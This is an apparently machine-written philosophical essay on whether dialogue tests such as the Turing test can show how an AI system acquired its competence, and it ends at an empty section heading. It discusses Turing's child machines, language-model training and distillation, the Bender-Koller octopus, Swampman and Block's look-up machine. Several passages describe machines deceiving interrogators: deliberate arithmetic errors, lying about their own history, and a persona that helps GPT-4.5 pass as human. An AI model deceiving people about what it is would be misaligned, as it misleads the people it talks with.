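# Can behavioural tests establish how an AI system acquired its competence?

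## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A behavioural test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses only the system's responses to inputs that an examiner chooses. When the inputs and responses are all text, it is a dialogue test. The best-known example is the imitation game, or Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. Most of the debate since then has been about what passing would show about a machine's intelligence. A separate question is whether the machine's answers can show how it acquired the ability to give them: by learning in the world, by learning from text alone, by copying another system, or by accident.

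Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, imagined a short oral examination that makes the question concrete. A witness has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan. The witness agrees, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind that comparison. The witness objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

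Suppose this exchange arrives as a typed page with no names on it. The witness could be a person who has been cold in January and eaten Christmas dinners. It could be a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of human writing, or a second language model trained on the first one's answers and on little of that writing. It could also be an exact duplicate of the person, formed by chance a moment before the examination began, like Swampman in the philosopher Donald Davidson's thought experiment. The page reads the same in all four cases. A present-day model could also reproduce this particular exchange from memory, since Turing's paper has been in circulation for over seventy years and was very probably in the model's training data.

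### Competence, mechanism and causal history

An AI system's competence, its mechanism and its causal history are three different things. Competence is a stable ability to perform well across a range of tasks, rather than a single good performance. The mechanism is whatever happens inside the system to produce its current behaviour. The causal history is the chain of events that gave the system its current competence.

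A sum from the same paper shows how distinct competence, mechanism and history can be. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764 and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The hundreds digit is one too low, as happens when someone forgets to carry. The reply is weak evidence about competence, because people who can add make slips like this one. The mechanism might be an honest slip or a deliberate mistake. Turing remarks later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The history is also open, since a programmer might have written a rule for making such mistakes, or the machine might have picked up the habit from a large stock of human sums. Fifty more sums would show whether the witness can add, but they might reveal very little about the mechanism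 or the history.

Turing gave two more cases of this kind, though for other purposes. He argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine (one that jumps between definite states), so that an interrogator who questioned both could not tell them apart. Yet engineers built the discrete-state machine to behave as it does, while the computer follows a table that describes that machine. He also observed that watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it contains a random element, because a machine that consults the digits of π can produce much the same effect.

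In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) list the kinds of evidence that bear on disputes about language models: a model's behaviour, its internal representations and computations, and its history, including its training data and learning objective. They argue that behaviour alone cannot close the gap between performance and competence, and that researchers must also examine how the model processes information. This use of "competence" is more demanding because it includes a condition on mechanism. If the word means only a stable ability, it leaves both mechanism and history open.

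### The rules of the imitation game

Turing introduced the game with a man, a woman and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator knows the two players only as X and Y, asks them typed questions, and must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, with a human as the other player, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The questions can be about almost any subject, but the interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, or demand a practical demonstration.

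The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how many rounds it should have. He did predict that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Millière and Buckner treat this figure as the threshold for passing. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, distinguishes the prediction from that threshold. Turing's text supports this reading, since he presents the figure only as a forecast.

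The game does require the interrogator to judge origin in one coarse respect, by picking out the machine. But a machine does well when interrogators get this wrong, so when it passes, the conversation has failed to reveal even this basic fact about a player's history.

Turing dealt with the finer facts about origin through the game's conditions of entry. He wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner", and he worried about a person reared from a single skin cell, whom he would not have counted as a constructed thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. Somebody would have to check this before play began, since the interrogator's questions could not be relied on to establish it. He also wanted to allow machines built by a largely experimental method, whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work. Present-day language models fit that description rather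 well.

### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 had 340 billion weights. The weights start at random values. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "The cat is on the", it might predict "mat". The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Millière and Buckner describe billions of such steps, over a corpus that contained 3.6 trillion tokens in PaLM 2's case.

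Pretraining makes a model fluent, but it gives the model no preference for true or helpful text. Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to the same prompt, a second program learns to predict their rankings, and training then adjusts the model's weights to favour replies that the second program scores highly. Developers also set tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematical problems or code, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, gains in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training. This later training also blurs the idea of learning "from text alone", because a model that writes code and has it run also learns from the results.

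In distillation, a developer collects one model's outputs and trains another to reproduce them. The second model can discuss sonnets and winter capably even though much of what it learned came from the first model's answers. Probably few models learn only from another model's outputs or only from human writing, because a distilled model has often had some pretraining of its own and ordinary web text now contains a good deal that other models wrote.

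A finished model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while a user talks to it. The model can still adapt to its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, after being shown a few English sentences with French translations, it will translate the next one. An examiner therefore tests only the result of a process that finished earlier. If two different histories produced identical weights, and the same software ran both models, every possible reply would have the same probability from each, so no conversation could tell them apart. Histories that produce different weights may lead to some difference in what the models write, but whether an examiner can find it is an empirical question.

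Knowing a system's history helps predict how it will do on new tasks. Millière and Buckner compare a model that has seen the test questions in training (data contamination) to a student who found the answer key on the internet. The student may get a perfect mark that doesn't predict how they will do on next week's paper. History also matters for understanding, if philosophers called content externalists are right that what a word is about depends partly on the speaker's relations, often past ones, to the thing itself. It matters for claims about consciousness too. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". A model that has learned from many human descriptions of feeling can be expected to produce more of them whether or not it feels anything, so its reports are weaker evidence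 of feeling than the same words from a speaker who had not learned from such descriptions.

### Three strengths of claim

A defender of behavioural tests could make stronger or weaker claims about a system's history, meaning how it acquired its competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes four readings of the test by how strongly they link passing to intelligence. On the strictest, passing is logically necessary and sufficient for intelligence, and on a weaker one it is only sufficient. On a third, passing is a criterion, which establishes intelligence when joined to other truths about the system. On the last, passing makes intelligence more probable. The same division applies to history, except that nobody needs to claim that every system with a given history would pass. The remaining claims are that a pass entails a certain history, that it makes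 that history probable, and that it is evidence for that history only together with background knowledge.

A single possible counterexample defeats the claim of entailment. For the corresponding claim about intelligence, philosophers' usual counterexample is Ned Block's look-up machine, which finds every reply in a stored table of possible conversations. One answer is that no such machine could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Drew McDermott's estimate that a table for fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 nodes, far too many for the observable universe. A defender could then limit the claim to what is physically possible rather than logically possible, although this would not rule out other kinds of mere simulation. The same limit helps much less with claims about history, because developers routinely distil models. A defender who says that only a model with direct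 exposure to human writing could sustain the sonnet examination would still have to answer that counterexample.

The claim of probability needs a little arithmetic. Let H be one history and K a rival. Then

odds of H over K after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the result given H, divided by its probability given K. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

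Recent imitation games provide data on the coarsest contrast, between a person and a machine. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026) describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a model at the same time, then said which was the person. Some models had instructions to adopt a particular human character, or "persona". Because the interrogator must pick exactly one of the two, readers can calculate the likelihood ratio for the verdict "this one is the person" from the published share of trials in which interrogators picked the model.

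| Machine in the game (UC San Diego) | How often interrogators took it for the person | Likelihood ratio, person over machine |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | 1.8 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 0.4 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the shares. The verdict that a witness is human is decent evidence that it is when the machine is ELIZA, but the same verdict favours the machine by almost three to one when it is GPT-4.5 with a persona. The comparison between the two GPT-4.5 rows is more telling, because the evidence changed direction even though the model's training was the same and only the instructions differed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish experiment of 36 games in which judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 incorrect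 ones, and were undecided in 3 games, which is almost no evidence either way.

Longer games and more expert interrogators could shift these ratios, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science maintains that no reported test has yet met Turing's specifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that enough long games against skilled players can make the probability of passing by luck as small as one likes. But repeated games do not rule out that the system acquired its competence by accident, since a chance duplicate of a competent speaker would go on speaking competently for as long as anyone questioned it.

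The remaining claim, that a pass is evidence only when combined with other facts, fits these figures best. Those facts must not already contain the conclusion, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states for the case of minds. An examiner who questions a student about a sonnet usually knows that the student is human, has a limited memory and has not seen the questions. These facts do not establish how the student learned about poetry, but together with good improvised answers they make it unlikely that the student has, in Turing's phrase, "learnt it parrot fashion". The same answers from a system with an unknown training corpus do not support the same inference.

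In an example from the philosopher James Moor, a machine passes the test, and the examiner later learns that a person was secretly operating it by remote control. This new background information doesn't change the transcript, but the examiner now has to reassess what the transcript was evidence of.

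## Turing's plan to educate a machine and then examine it

Turing wanted to build a simple machine, teach it much as people teach a child, and then enter it in the imitation game. He developed this plan in a 1948 report, his 1950 paper and a radio discussion in January 1952. Long before Moor's example, in a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester in about 1951, he warned that somebody could choose a learning machine's experiences to give it a structure decided on in advance. He thought this nearly as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

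### How the teaching would work

The plan began as a way to save labour. Turing guessed that a machine could play the imitation game well with about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he considered how an adult mind develops. He named three components: the mind's initial state, its education, and its experience other than education.

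Turing hoped the initial state would be simple. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and thought a programmer might be able to write that much. He didn't expect anyone to get it right at the first attempt, so experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The history of a machine that finally did well would therefore include the designs its makers had tried and dropped before its first lesson.

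The 1948 report had already described some candidates, which Turing called unorganised machines because their parts were connected largely at random. According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, he hoped that training could organise one of them into a general-purpose computer, as he supposed it organised an infant's cortex. His A-type and B-type machines were networks of simple artificial neurons. The P-type was a Turing machine (an abstract computer that follows a table of instructions) with parts of its table missing. The machine filled the gaps with tentative entries, which a "pain" signal cancelled and a "pleasure" signal made permanent. Turing tried to teach a P-type and found the results disappointing. His method included letting it run under continuous pain, and it "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

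Turing also saw a limit to what rewards and punishments could teach. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment. Twenty yes-or-no signals can pick out one possibility from about a million, which is very little for learning a poem. A child who learned to recite "Casabianca" this way would "feel very sore indeed" if every "no" were a blow. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, through which a teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. For example, if the machine had stored the facts that its teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything its teacher says is true, it could combine them into an instruction, and it would be built to start the homework in response.

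A teacher who counted the rewards and punishments could also use this limit to work out where an ability came from. If a pupil recites a long poem after only a hundred of them and no other lessons, most of the poem must have come from somewhere else, such as the original program. Someone who heard the recitation but didn't know the count could not draw that conclusion.

Other experience is harder to keep count of. Turing observed in 1948 that people often communicate with one another and continually receive visual and other stimuli, all of which change their behaviour. He considered a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels that would "roam the countryside" and find things out for itself, but rejected the idea as too slow and impracticable. He preferred a "brain" with few organs, although he doubted that it could learn languages because they seemed to depend too much on sense organs and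 locomotion. If that doubt had been right, fluent conversation would have been good evidence that a machine had sensed and moved about in the world.

By 1950 Turing was less sure that a machine would need a body to learn language. He wrote that Helen Keller's education showed that teaching is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller could neither see nor hear, but she did have touch, so her case doesn't show that a pupil can do without a body. Turing recommended trying both to teach a machine an abstract activity such as chess and to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English as a child is taught. Language models have since learned to converse largely from text, so we cannot infer from fluency alone that a system learned through a body and senses, as his earlier doubt would have allowed.

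Turing also thought it wise to give the machine a random element, because he saw learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic search that starts at 51 reaches the answer, 81, on its thirty-first try. A random search may repeat itself, but it needs no record of past attempts and cannot get stuck in a long stretch without solutions. Turing expected that very many forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher, so he favoured the random method. Two copies of the same child machine could therefore have identical lessons and both satisfy the teacher, yet differ internally. Even a complete record of the lessons would not be enough to determine how a machine turned out unless it included the random choices.

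Turing wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. The teacher would therefore know a lot about the machine's history but little about its mechanism, while an outsider might know neither. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a new number.

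### "A gross form of cheating"

In the 1951 lecture, Turing considered what would prove that a machine can closely simulate the human mind. Bernardo Gonçalves (2024) quotes the argument at length in *Passed the Turing Test*. Turing said that only the machine's actual reactions to circumstances could prove it, if anything could. He granted that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but did not think this would be conclusive, because the machine would keep making one kind of error that neither it nor anyone arguing with it could correct. He thought a machine that learned from experience would be much more impressive, and that a suitable choice of experiences, or "education", could speed up the process. But he warned that it would be quite easy to arrange the experiences so that they automatically built the machine into "a previously intended form", which would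 be "a gross form of cheating".

Turing said how an examiner could detect the over-elaborate machine, but he gave no such sign for the machine with the rigged education. His own P-type suggests why a sign might be hard to find. One teacher could set a P-type sums, rewarding right answers and punishing wrong ones, without ever seeing the machine's table. A second teacher could write out a complete table for addition in advance, then watch each tentative entry in another P-type and send pleasure if it matches the prepared table and pain if it doesn't. The second teacher would really be programming the machine, only slowly. But if both machines start from the same state and end up with the same table, they will give the same answers to every later question and respond in the same way to every correction, so no examination could tell them apart.

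Turing's warning to "be careful" about how the experiences were arranged makes sense only if honest teaching and cheating can lead to the same good result. If cheating always showed in the answers, the examination would detect it, and a teacher would have no special reason to take care.

The boundary between education and cheating is not sharp, because any teacher who chooses exercises intends some outcome, even if only that the pupil can add. The difference seems to be that an honest teacher aims at behaviour, while a cheat aims at a particular internal structure. A teacher who cannot see inside the machine would find it hard to cheat in this way. In the lecture, Turing proposed to have the machine taught by a schoolmaster who, in words that Proudfoot quotes, "is forbidden any detailed knowledge of the inner workings of the machine". The mechanic who built it could keep it running, and could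 return it to an earlier state if it seemed to malfunction, but could take no part in the teaching. Turing said that this arrangement would serve only to test the mechanic's good faith, and that nobody would adopt it at the experimental stage. His safeguard against a dishonest history was thus a restriction on who taught the machine and what they knew about it, and did not involve the judge's questions.

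Proudfoot uses Turing's remarks about credit to explain why he cared, even if the machine's reactions were what counted, and this is probably the best explanation. Turing wanted the child machine to acquire initiative as well as discipline. A teacher does not claim credit for discoveries a child makes independently, and he thought the same should hold for a machine that had begun to make its own choices. In the example of the two P-types, the second teacher would deserve the credit for the sums, as would a man inside the machine.

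Turing did not object to deception during the game itself. In a 1952 radio discussion with Max Newman, Geoffrey Jefferson and Richard Braithwaite (Turing Archive, *AMT/B/6*), he said that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like" (quoted in Proudfoot, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, IEEE Spectrum). But he also thought some human traits would appear without tricks, and suggested that emotions were likely to arise as a by-product of "genuine teaching". He had written in 1950 that human fallibility would arise in much the same way, although earlier in that paper he had the machine insert arithmetical errors on purpose. He told readers to reconcile the two passages for themselves.

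In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Bernardo Gonçalves concludes from the cheating passage that a machine is a valid player only if nobody has specially prepared it for the test. Turing's 1950 paper does not support so strict a rule. Turing allows any digital computer with "an appropriate programme", and his objection to using sixty programmers is that it would be slow, not that it would be illegitimate. Even the sentence about fallibility, which Gonçalves cites in support, describes teaching as a way of "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game". Gonçalves's reading is more convincing as an account of what Turing thought would persuade sceptics.

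On the same reading, Gonçalves argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, have now passed the test, because their basic structure is relatively simple and their abilities grow with training, without preprogramming or special tricks. The evidence for this comes from what researchers know about how the models were built, which a judge could not have learned from the conversation. The claim that no special tricks were involved is also doubtful, because GPT-4.5's success in the UC San Diego games depended heavily on its persona, which looks very much like special preparation.

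### What reaches the judge

An early program shows how a machine's teacher can know where its competence came from when a judge cannot. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote what he called a child machine for EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge. As Proudfoot describes it, the program simulated a small child on a shopping trip and learned which shops stocked which goods. When it later had to fetch something, it could go directly to the right shop. Someone who had watched the earlier trips would know how it had come to do this, but someone who saw only the last trip could not tell it from a program whose author had typed in the list of shops.

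The judge in the imitation game sees how the machine performs after its education, but not the education itself. The judge can ask the witness how it learned, but the rules allow the machine to lie, and the machine would lose the game by describing its schooling truthfully. The human player wants the judge to succeed but knows nothing about the machine's past. The rules require the machine to be a digital computer but do not specify how it got its program. The judge also cannot be expected to have much specialist knowledge, because Turing stipulated that this person "should not be expert about machines" (quoted by Gonçalves).

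In 1948 Turing suggested programming a "teaching policy" into a computer along with an unorganised machine, letting the whole system run, and then breaking in "as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to check its progress. The inspector could know the policy and compare one visit with the next, which nobody in the 1950 game is in a position to do.

A judge can, however, teach the witness something during the conversation. Suppose the judge invents a card game, explains the rules and corrects the witness's first mistake. If the witness then plays properly, the judge has good evidence of how it acquired that ability, because the judge gave the lesson. The lesson would also expose the over-elaborate machine of the 1951 lecture, which could not take correction. But a machine with a rigged education might be an excellent learner, perhaps because its maker intended it to be. The card game would not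 show how the witness acquired its English, its arithmetic or its ability to learn card games.

Turing's claim about education was too cautious to let a judge who found a machine intelligent infer that it had been educated. He called education essential "in practice", and for producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. He had also conceded that an elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests without it. Proudfoot's two accounts of Turing would support the inference if both were true without exception. *Child machines* attributes to him the view that a child, human or machine, becomes intelligent only through education. Her IEEE Spectrum article takes his message to be that ordinary interaction is enough to tell whether something thinks.

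### Whether a machine must learn in order to pass

Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) go further in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, arguing that a machine would need "a considerable period of acculturation" in a human society before it could pass the imitation game. They argue that the game tests a specifically human and social kind of intelligence, which includes recognising a social context, imagining other people's points of view and drawing on a large stock of shared knowledge. They favour the hypothesis that human brains evolved chiefly to support abilities like these. If so, culture is not something to add once the individual intelligence is finished. People also accumulate this shared knowledge as they grow up, and there is far too much of it for a designer to put in deliberately.

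A mathematical example supports the contrast between learning and design. If all computer programs are numbered in a list, then for any number *n* there is a table that shows which of the first *n* programs eventually stop on each of the first *n* inputs. The table is finite, so some program contains it. But no general procedure can produce the right table for every *n*, because it would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936. With such a procedure, one could find out whether program *i* stops on input *j* by producing a table large enough to include both and looking up the answer. A learner can still arrive at the table for any given *n*. It starts with a zero in every cell, runs each program on each input for longer and longer, and changes a zero to a one whenever a program stops. After a finite time every entry is correct, although the learner cannot detect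 when this has happened.

This learner is an ordinary program except that it never finishes, and Edmonds and Gershenson concede that the comparison may not satisfy formalists. Their example rules out a general method of designing the tables, but it does not show that a particular table must have been learned. Each correct table exists, and someone could arrive at exactly the learner's table by lucky guesses. Edmonds and Gershenson also do not show that holding a conversation is a problem of this kind.

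More damagingly, they concede that once a machine has learned a culture, somebody could "compile" the results into a static machine that no longer learns, and that this might pass a single short test. They expect a longer test to expose it, because the machine would have to learn about the conversation itself. They compare it to a person who keeps old memories but can hardly form new ones, and who seems normal only for a while. That is a good reason to prefer long tests, but a long test detects only learning during the test. A machine that can learn during the test could still have received all its earlier knowledge as a copy.

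The argument therefore makes a learning history likely but not necessary. It is strongest against design by hand, and the size of present-day models adds some support. At Turing's rate of work, his sixty programmers would need over 15,000 years to write out PaLM 2's 340 billion weights, even at one digit per weight, although a handwritten program might be much shorter. The argument is weaker on which system did the learning, since a compiled copy can pass without having learned anything itself. It also does not establish that the learning took place among people. GPT-4.5, which learned from text and from later training by its developers, did well in the UC San Diego games without living in any human society. Those games were shorter than the extended test Edmonds and Gershenson had in mind, but they show that a machine can learn enough about a culture from its members' writing to pass a short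 test.

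## Cases of competence with an unusual origin

The compiled machine that Edmonds and Gershenson describe would get its knowledge of a culture from what another machine had learned. Philosophers have imagined stranger histories, mostly in arguments about whether a system thinks or means anything by its words. Their cases are also relevant to how a system acquired its competence, provided we track whether each one changes the system's past, its mechanism, or its present links to the things it talks about. Most change more than one of these.

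### Correspondents known only from their messages

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) uses "pen-pal" to mean the text-only Turing test. His version is much harder than Turing's five-minute game, because the candidate must be able to write as a real pen-pal could, to many people and for a lifetime if necessary. People must have built the candidate, but they can put anything inside it, including analogue devices as well as a digital computer.

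A person might write for decades to two correspondents, a woman in another town who has lived among the things she mentions and a machine that has only ever dealt with text. If the machine meets Harnad's standard, its letters are as good as hers. But Harnad's test can't establish whether the machine learned from text alone or is a robot that roamed the countryside for years, as Turing once imagined, before it began writing.

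A letter can also contain a photograph or an object. Harnad suggests enclosing a blue object and asking the pen-pal to comment on it, which a computer without sensors could not do. This tests what the correspondent can sense now. A machine fitted with a camera this morning might describe the object well, while a woman who went blind last year could not, although she saw blue things for most of her life. Many current language models accept photographs, so a photograph no longer separates a computer from a person as Harnad expected.

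Donald Davidson's 1990 essay "Turing's Test", reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), discusses a case similar to the pen-pal. Davidson simplifies the imitation game to a single object at the far end of a line. The object answers in good English and appears to know about the world. He thinks this is very unlikely to be an accident, so somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible. But the knowledge may belong to a programmer, who understood the words and gave the object only rules that connect words with other words. The interrogator can therefore infer that somebody learned English, but not that the object did.

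Davidson adds that we can usually learn a great deal about a person's history from a little observation, because we know in general how people learn to talk. With a computer, he says, we have "no basis for guessing" unless someone tells us or we watch it over time. That is too strong today, since anyone who knows how developers usually build language models can make a fair guess. But the guess rests mainly on knowledge of the industry rather than on the computer's answers.

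In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that specifies how a correspondent learned to reply. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and write to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it finds statistical patterns in the signals and eventually can predict accurately how B would answer A. It then cuts B off and answers in B's place. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that the octopus stands for a language model trained only on text.

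Bender and Koller expected the octopus's messages to reveal that it had learned only from text. If A sent instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus would not understand them, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, takes their claim to be that the octopus can fool people for a while but that more complicated queries would necessarily reveal its shallow understanding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) alters the story so that the castaways may never notice the substitution. It assumes that the octopus's past won't show in its messages, and asks whether they would still lack meaning. Only this version provides a case in which the transcript is the same but the past is different.

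Bender and Koller argue that language modelling cannot in principle lead to the learning of meaning, because it "only uses form as training data". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which quotes this argument, finds it convincing on some definitions of meaning but not on all. This main conclusion does not depend on the octopus being caught. Bender and Koller infer a lack of understanding from a known history, whereas a castaway holding a pile of telegrams would have to infer the history from the messages.

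The octopus also differs from B in two ways that the story does not separate, one in its past and one in its present. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus has no experience of the objects and, more importantly, no way of connecting them with the messages. If the octopus acquired a periscope the day before it cut the cable, nearly everything it knew about the islands would still come from telegrams, but it could now look at a coconut while A described one.

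The periscope might help the octopus quickly. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words map precisely onto those that vision models use for images, well enough to retrieve visual concepts from text alone. If so, telegrams may carry more information about how things look than the original story suggests, but without the periscope the octopus has no images to match them with.

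*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that the octopus's past must contain more than telegrams. In the original story the octopus joins the conversation because it is lonely, and a creature that joins for that reason must already have some concept and experience of communication. We can drop the loneliness, since the argument doesn't depend on why the octopus joins in. It is harder to drop the evolution and earlier life that made the octopus so intelligent. A language model starts from random weights and has nothing comparable.

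### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagines lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and returns their greetings in what sounds like English. It moves into his house and appears to write articles on the philosophy of language, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. Davidson credits Stephen Stich with a very similar example.

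Davidson denies that Swampman recognises anyone or means anything by his words, because Swampman has never met the people or learned the words. He allows that an accidental or artificial object could think, but Swampman would first need time to acquire a suitable history. Davidson returned to the example in another essay of 1990, where he treats an object's past dealings with things as essential to thought and the way it came into being as irrelevant. On this view, an exact replica that engineers built this morning would also mean nothing by its words. Swampman or the engineered replica might be able to talk about people and houses after spending years among them.

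*Knowing One's Own Mind* imagines competent English arising by accident, while the essay on Turing's test calls this too much to suppose. The two are compatible because Swampman only has to be possible, whereas the essay on Turing's test concerns what an interrogator may reasonably infer. An interrogator can dismiss Swampman as wildly improbable before the conversation begins. Nothing Swampman says during it will change how probable he is compared with Davidson, because Davidson would have said the same.

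*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* disputes this last point. Swampman appears in a different part of the swamp from Davidson, and at the instant of his creation he is not moving through time as a living person is. The article concludes that people would notice a difference, and that Swampman risks being "born radically insane". But someone who suddenly found himself in a slightly different place would more likely be puzzled than insane. The difference in place also seems easy to remove by having the replica form exactly where Davidson stood. A complete physical replica can also have its particles moving as his were. The article replies that its point would still hold in a metaphorical sense, but it is hard to see what difference an examiner could then observe.

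### Machines with prepared answers

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that converses as a person would, but by looking up stored replies. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type one after another in an hour is very large but finite. A large team of programmers picks out the "sensible" strings, those that read as conversations in which one party always replies reasonably, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, chooses one, and types its fourth sentence. In another version, the programmers store a tree with one prepared reply to each thing the interrogator might type at each point. The machine's size does not affect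 Block's argument, which requires only that the machine be logically possible.

To make the replies convincing, the programmers would have to give the machine a personality with a definite history. Block suggests using his Aunt Bertha's. An interrogator who asked the machine about its childhood would then get sensible, consistent answers describing Aunt Bertha's childhood, or one the programmers had made up for her.

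Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. But that person has to hear the questions, while the programmers finished their work before the interrogator typed anything, so the machine itself has the capacity to respond. Block still says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Whichever side is right about intelligence, the machine produces its replies differently from Aunt Bertha.

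The programmers are not essential to Block's example. He observes that the strings could, as a matter of logic, come into existence by themselves. The machine would then have no programmers whose intelligence it might display, and he still would not call it intelligent. The look-up machine could therefore have had a completely different past with the same mechanism.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a similar mechanism in *Sense and Content* (1983), in a passage that Byrne quotes in *Interpretivism*. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer has a vast but finite list of conditionals, each of which specifies what a typical human would do with a given past history and current stimulation. It can therefore make the body behave in any circumstances exactly as a human would. Peacocke calls the result a Martian marionette and denies that it has beliefs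 or desires.

Byrne finds this verdict debatable. He also argues that the Martians and the distance are misleading details, because our opinion of the Body's mental life should not change if somebody shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the Body's head. The shrunken version resembles a robot that Block describes. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle prepare responses to sights and sounds as well as to sentences.

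Unlike the typing machine, the Body has contact with its surroundings. It could pick up a blue object, turn it over and comment on the colour, and so pass the check that Harnad proposed for pen-pals. Its ability to do so would still come from the list. A system's success in dealing with objects today is therefore not enough to show that it acquired its competence by dealing with objects.

### What each case changes

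The table compares each system with an ordinary person who would give the same answers.

| Case | Same transcript? | Same mechanism? | Same past? | Present contact with the things discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-pal machine | Yes, for a lifetime | Left open | No, people built it; the rest is left open | Only through what arrives by letter |
| Octopus, as first told | Only until the harder messages | No | No, it learned from telegrams | Only through the cable |
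| Octopus that nobody notices | Yes | No | No, it learned from telegrams | Only through the cable |
| Swampman | Yes | Yes | No, he has none | Yes |
| Look-up machine | Yes, up to a set length | No | No, programmers prepared its replies | Only through typed text, except in the robot version |
| Body controlled from Mars | Yes | No | No, its behaviour comes from a prepared list | Yes |

Swampman is the only one of these cases that varies history while keeping everything internal the same. If he differs from Davidson in what he understands or means, their different histories must explain it. The octopus case doesn't isolate history in this way. A reader who feels that the octopus doesn't understand coconuts might be responding to how it learned, to its method of prediction or to the fact that it cannot see the beach.

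Davidson's essay on Turing's test borrows a case from Hilary Putnam that is similar to Swampman but milder. A speaker sees a dog and says "That's a dog". He has never met a dog before, but he grew up among creatures that look exactly like dogs, which Davidson calls "cogs". He is disposed to speak as we do, yet Davidson holds that his word applies to cogs. Unlike Swampman, this speaker has had a full upbringing, and only the animals in it were different. If an examiner asked where he learned the word, he might describe a childhood pet in detail, and the whole description would fit a dog.

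### Copied, distilled and compiled networks

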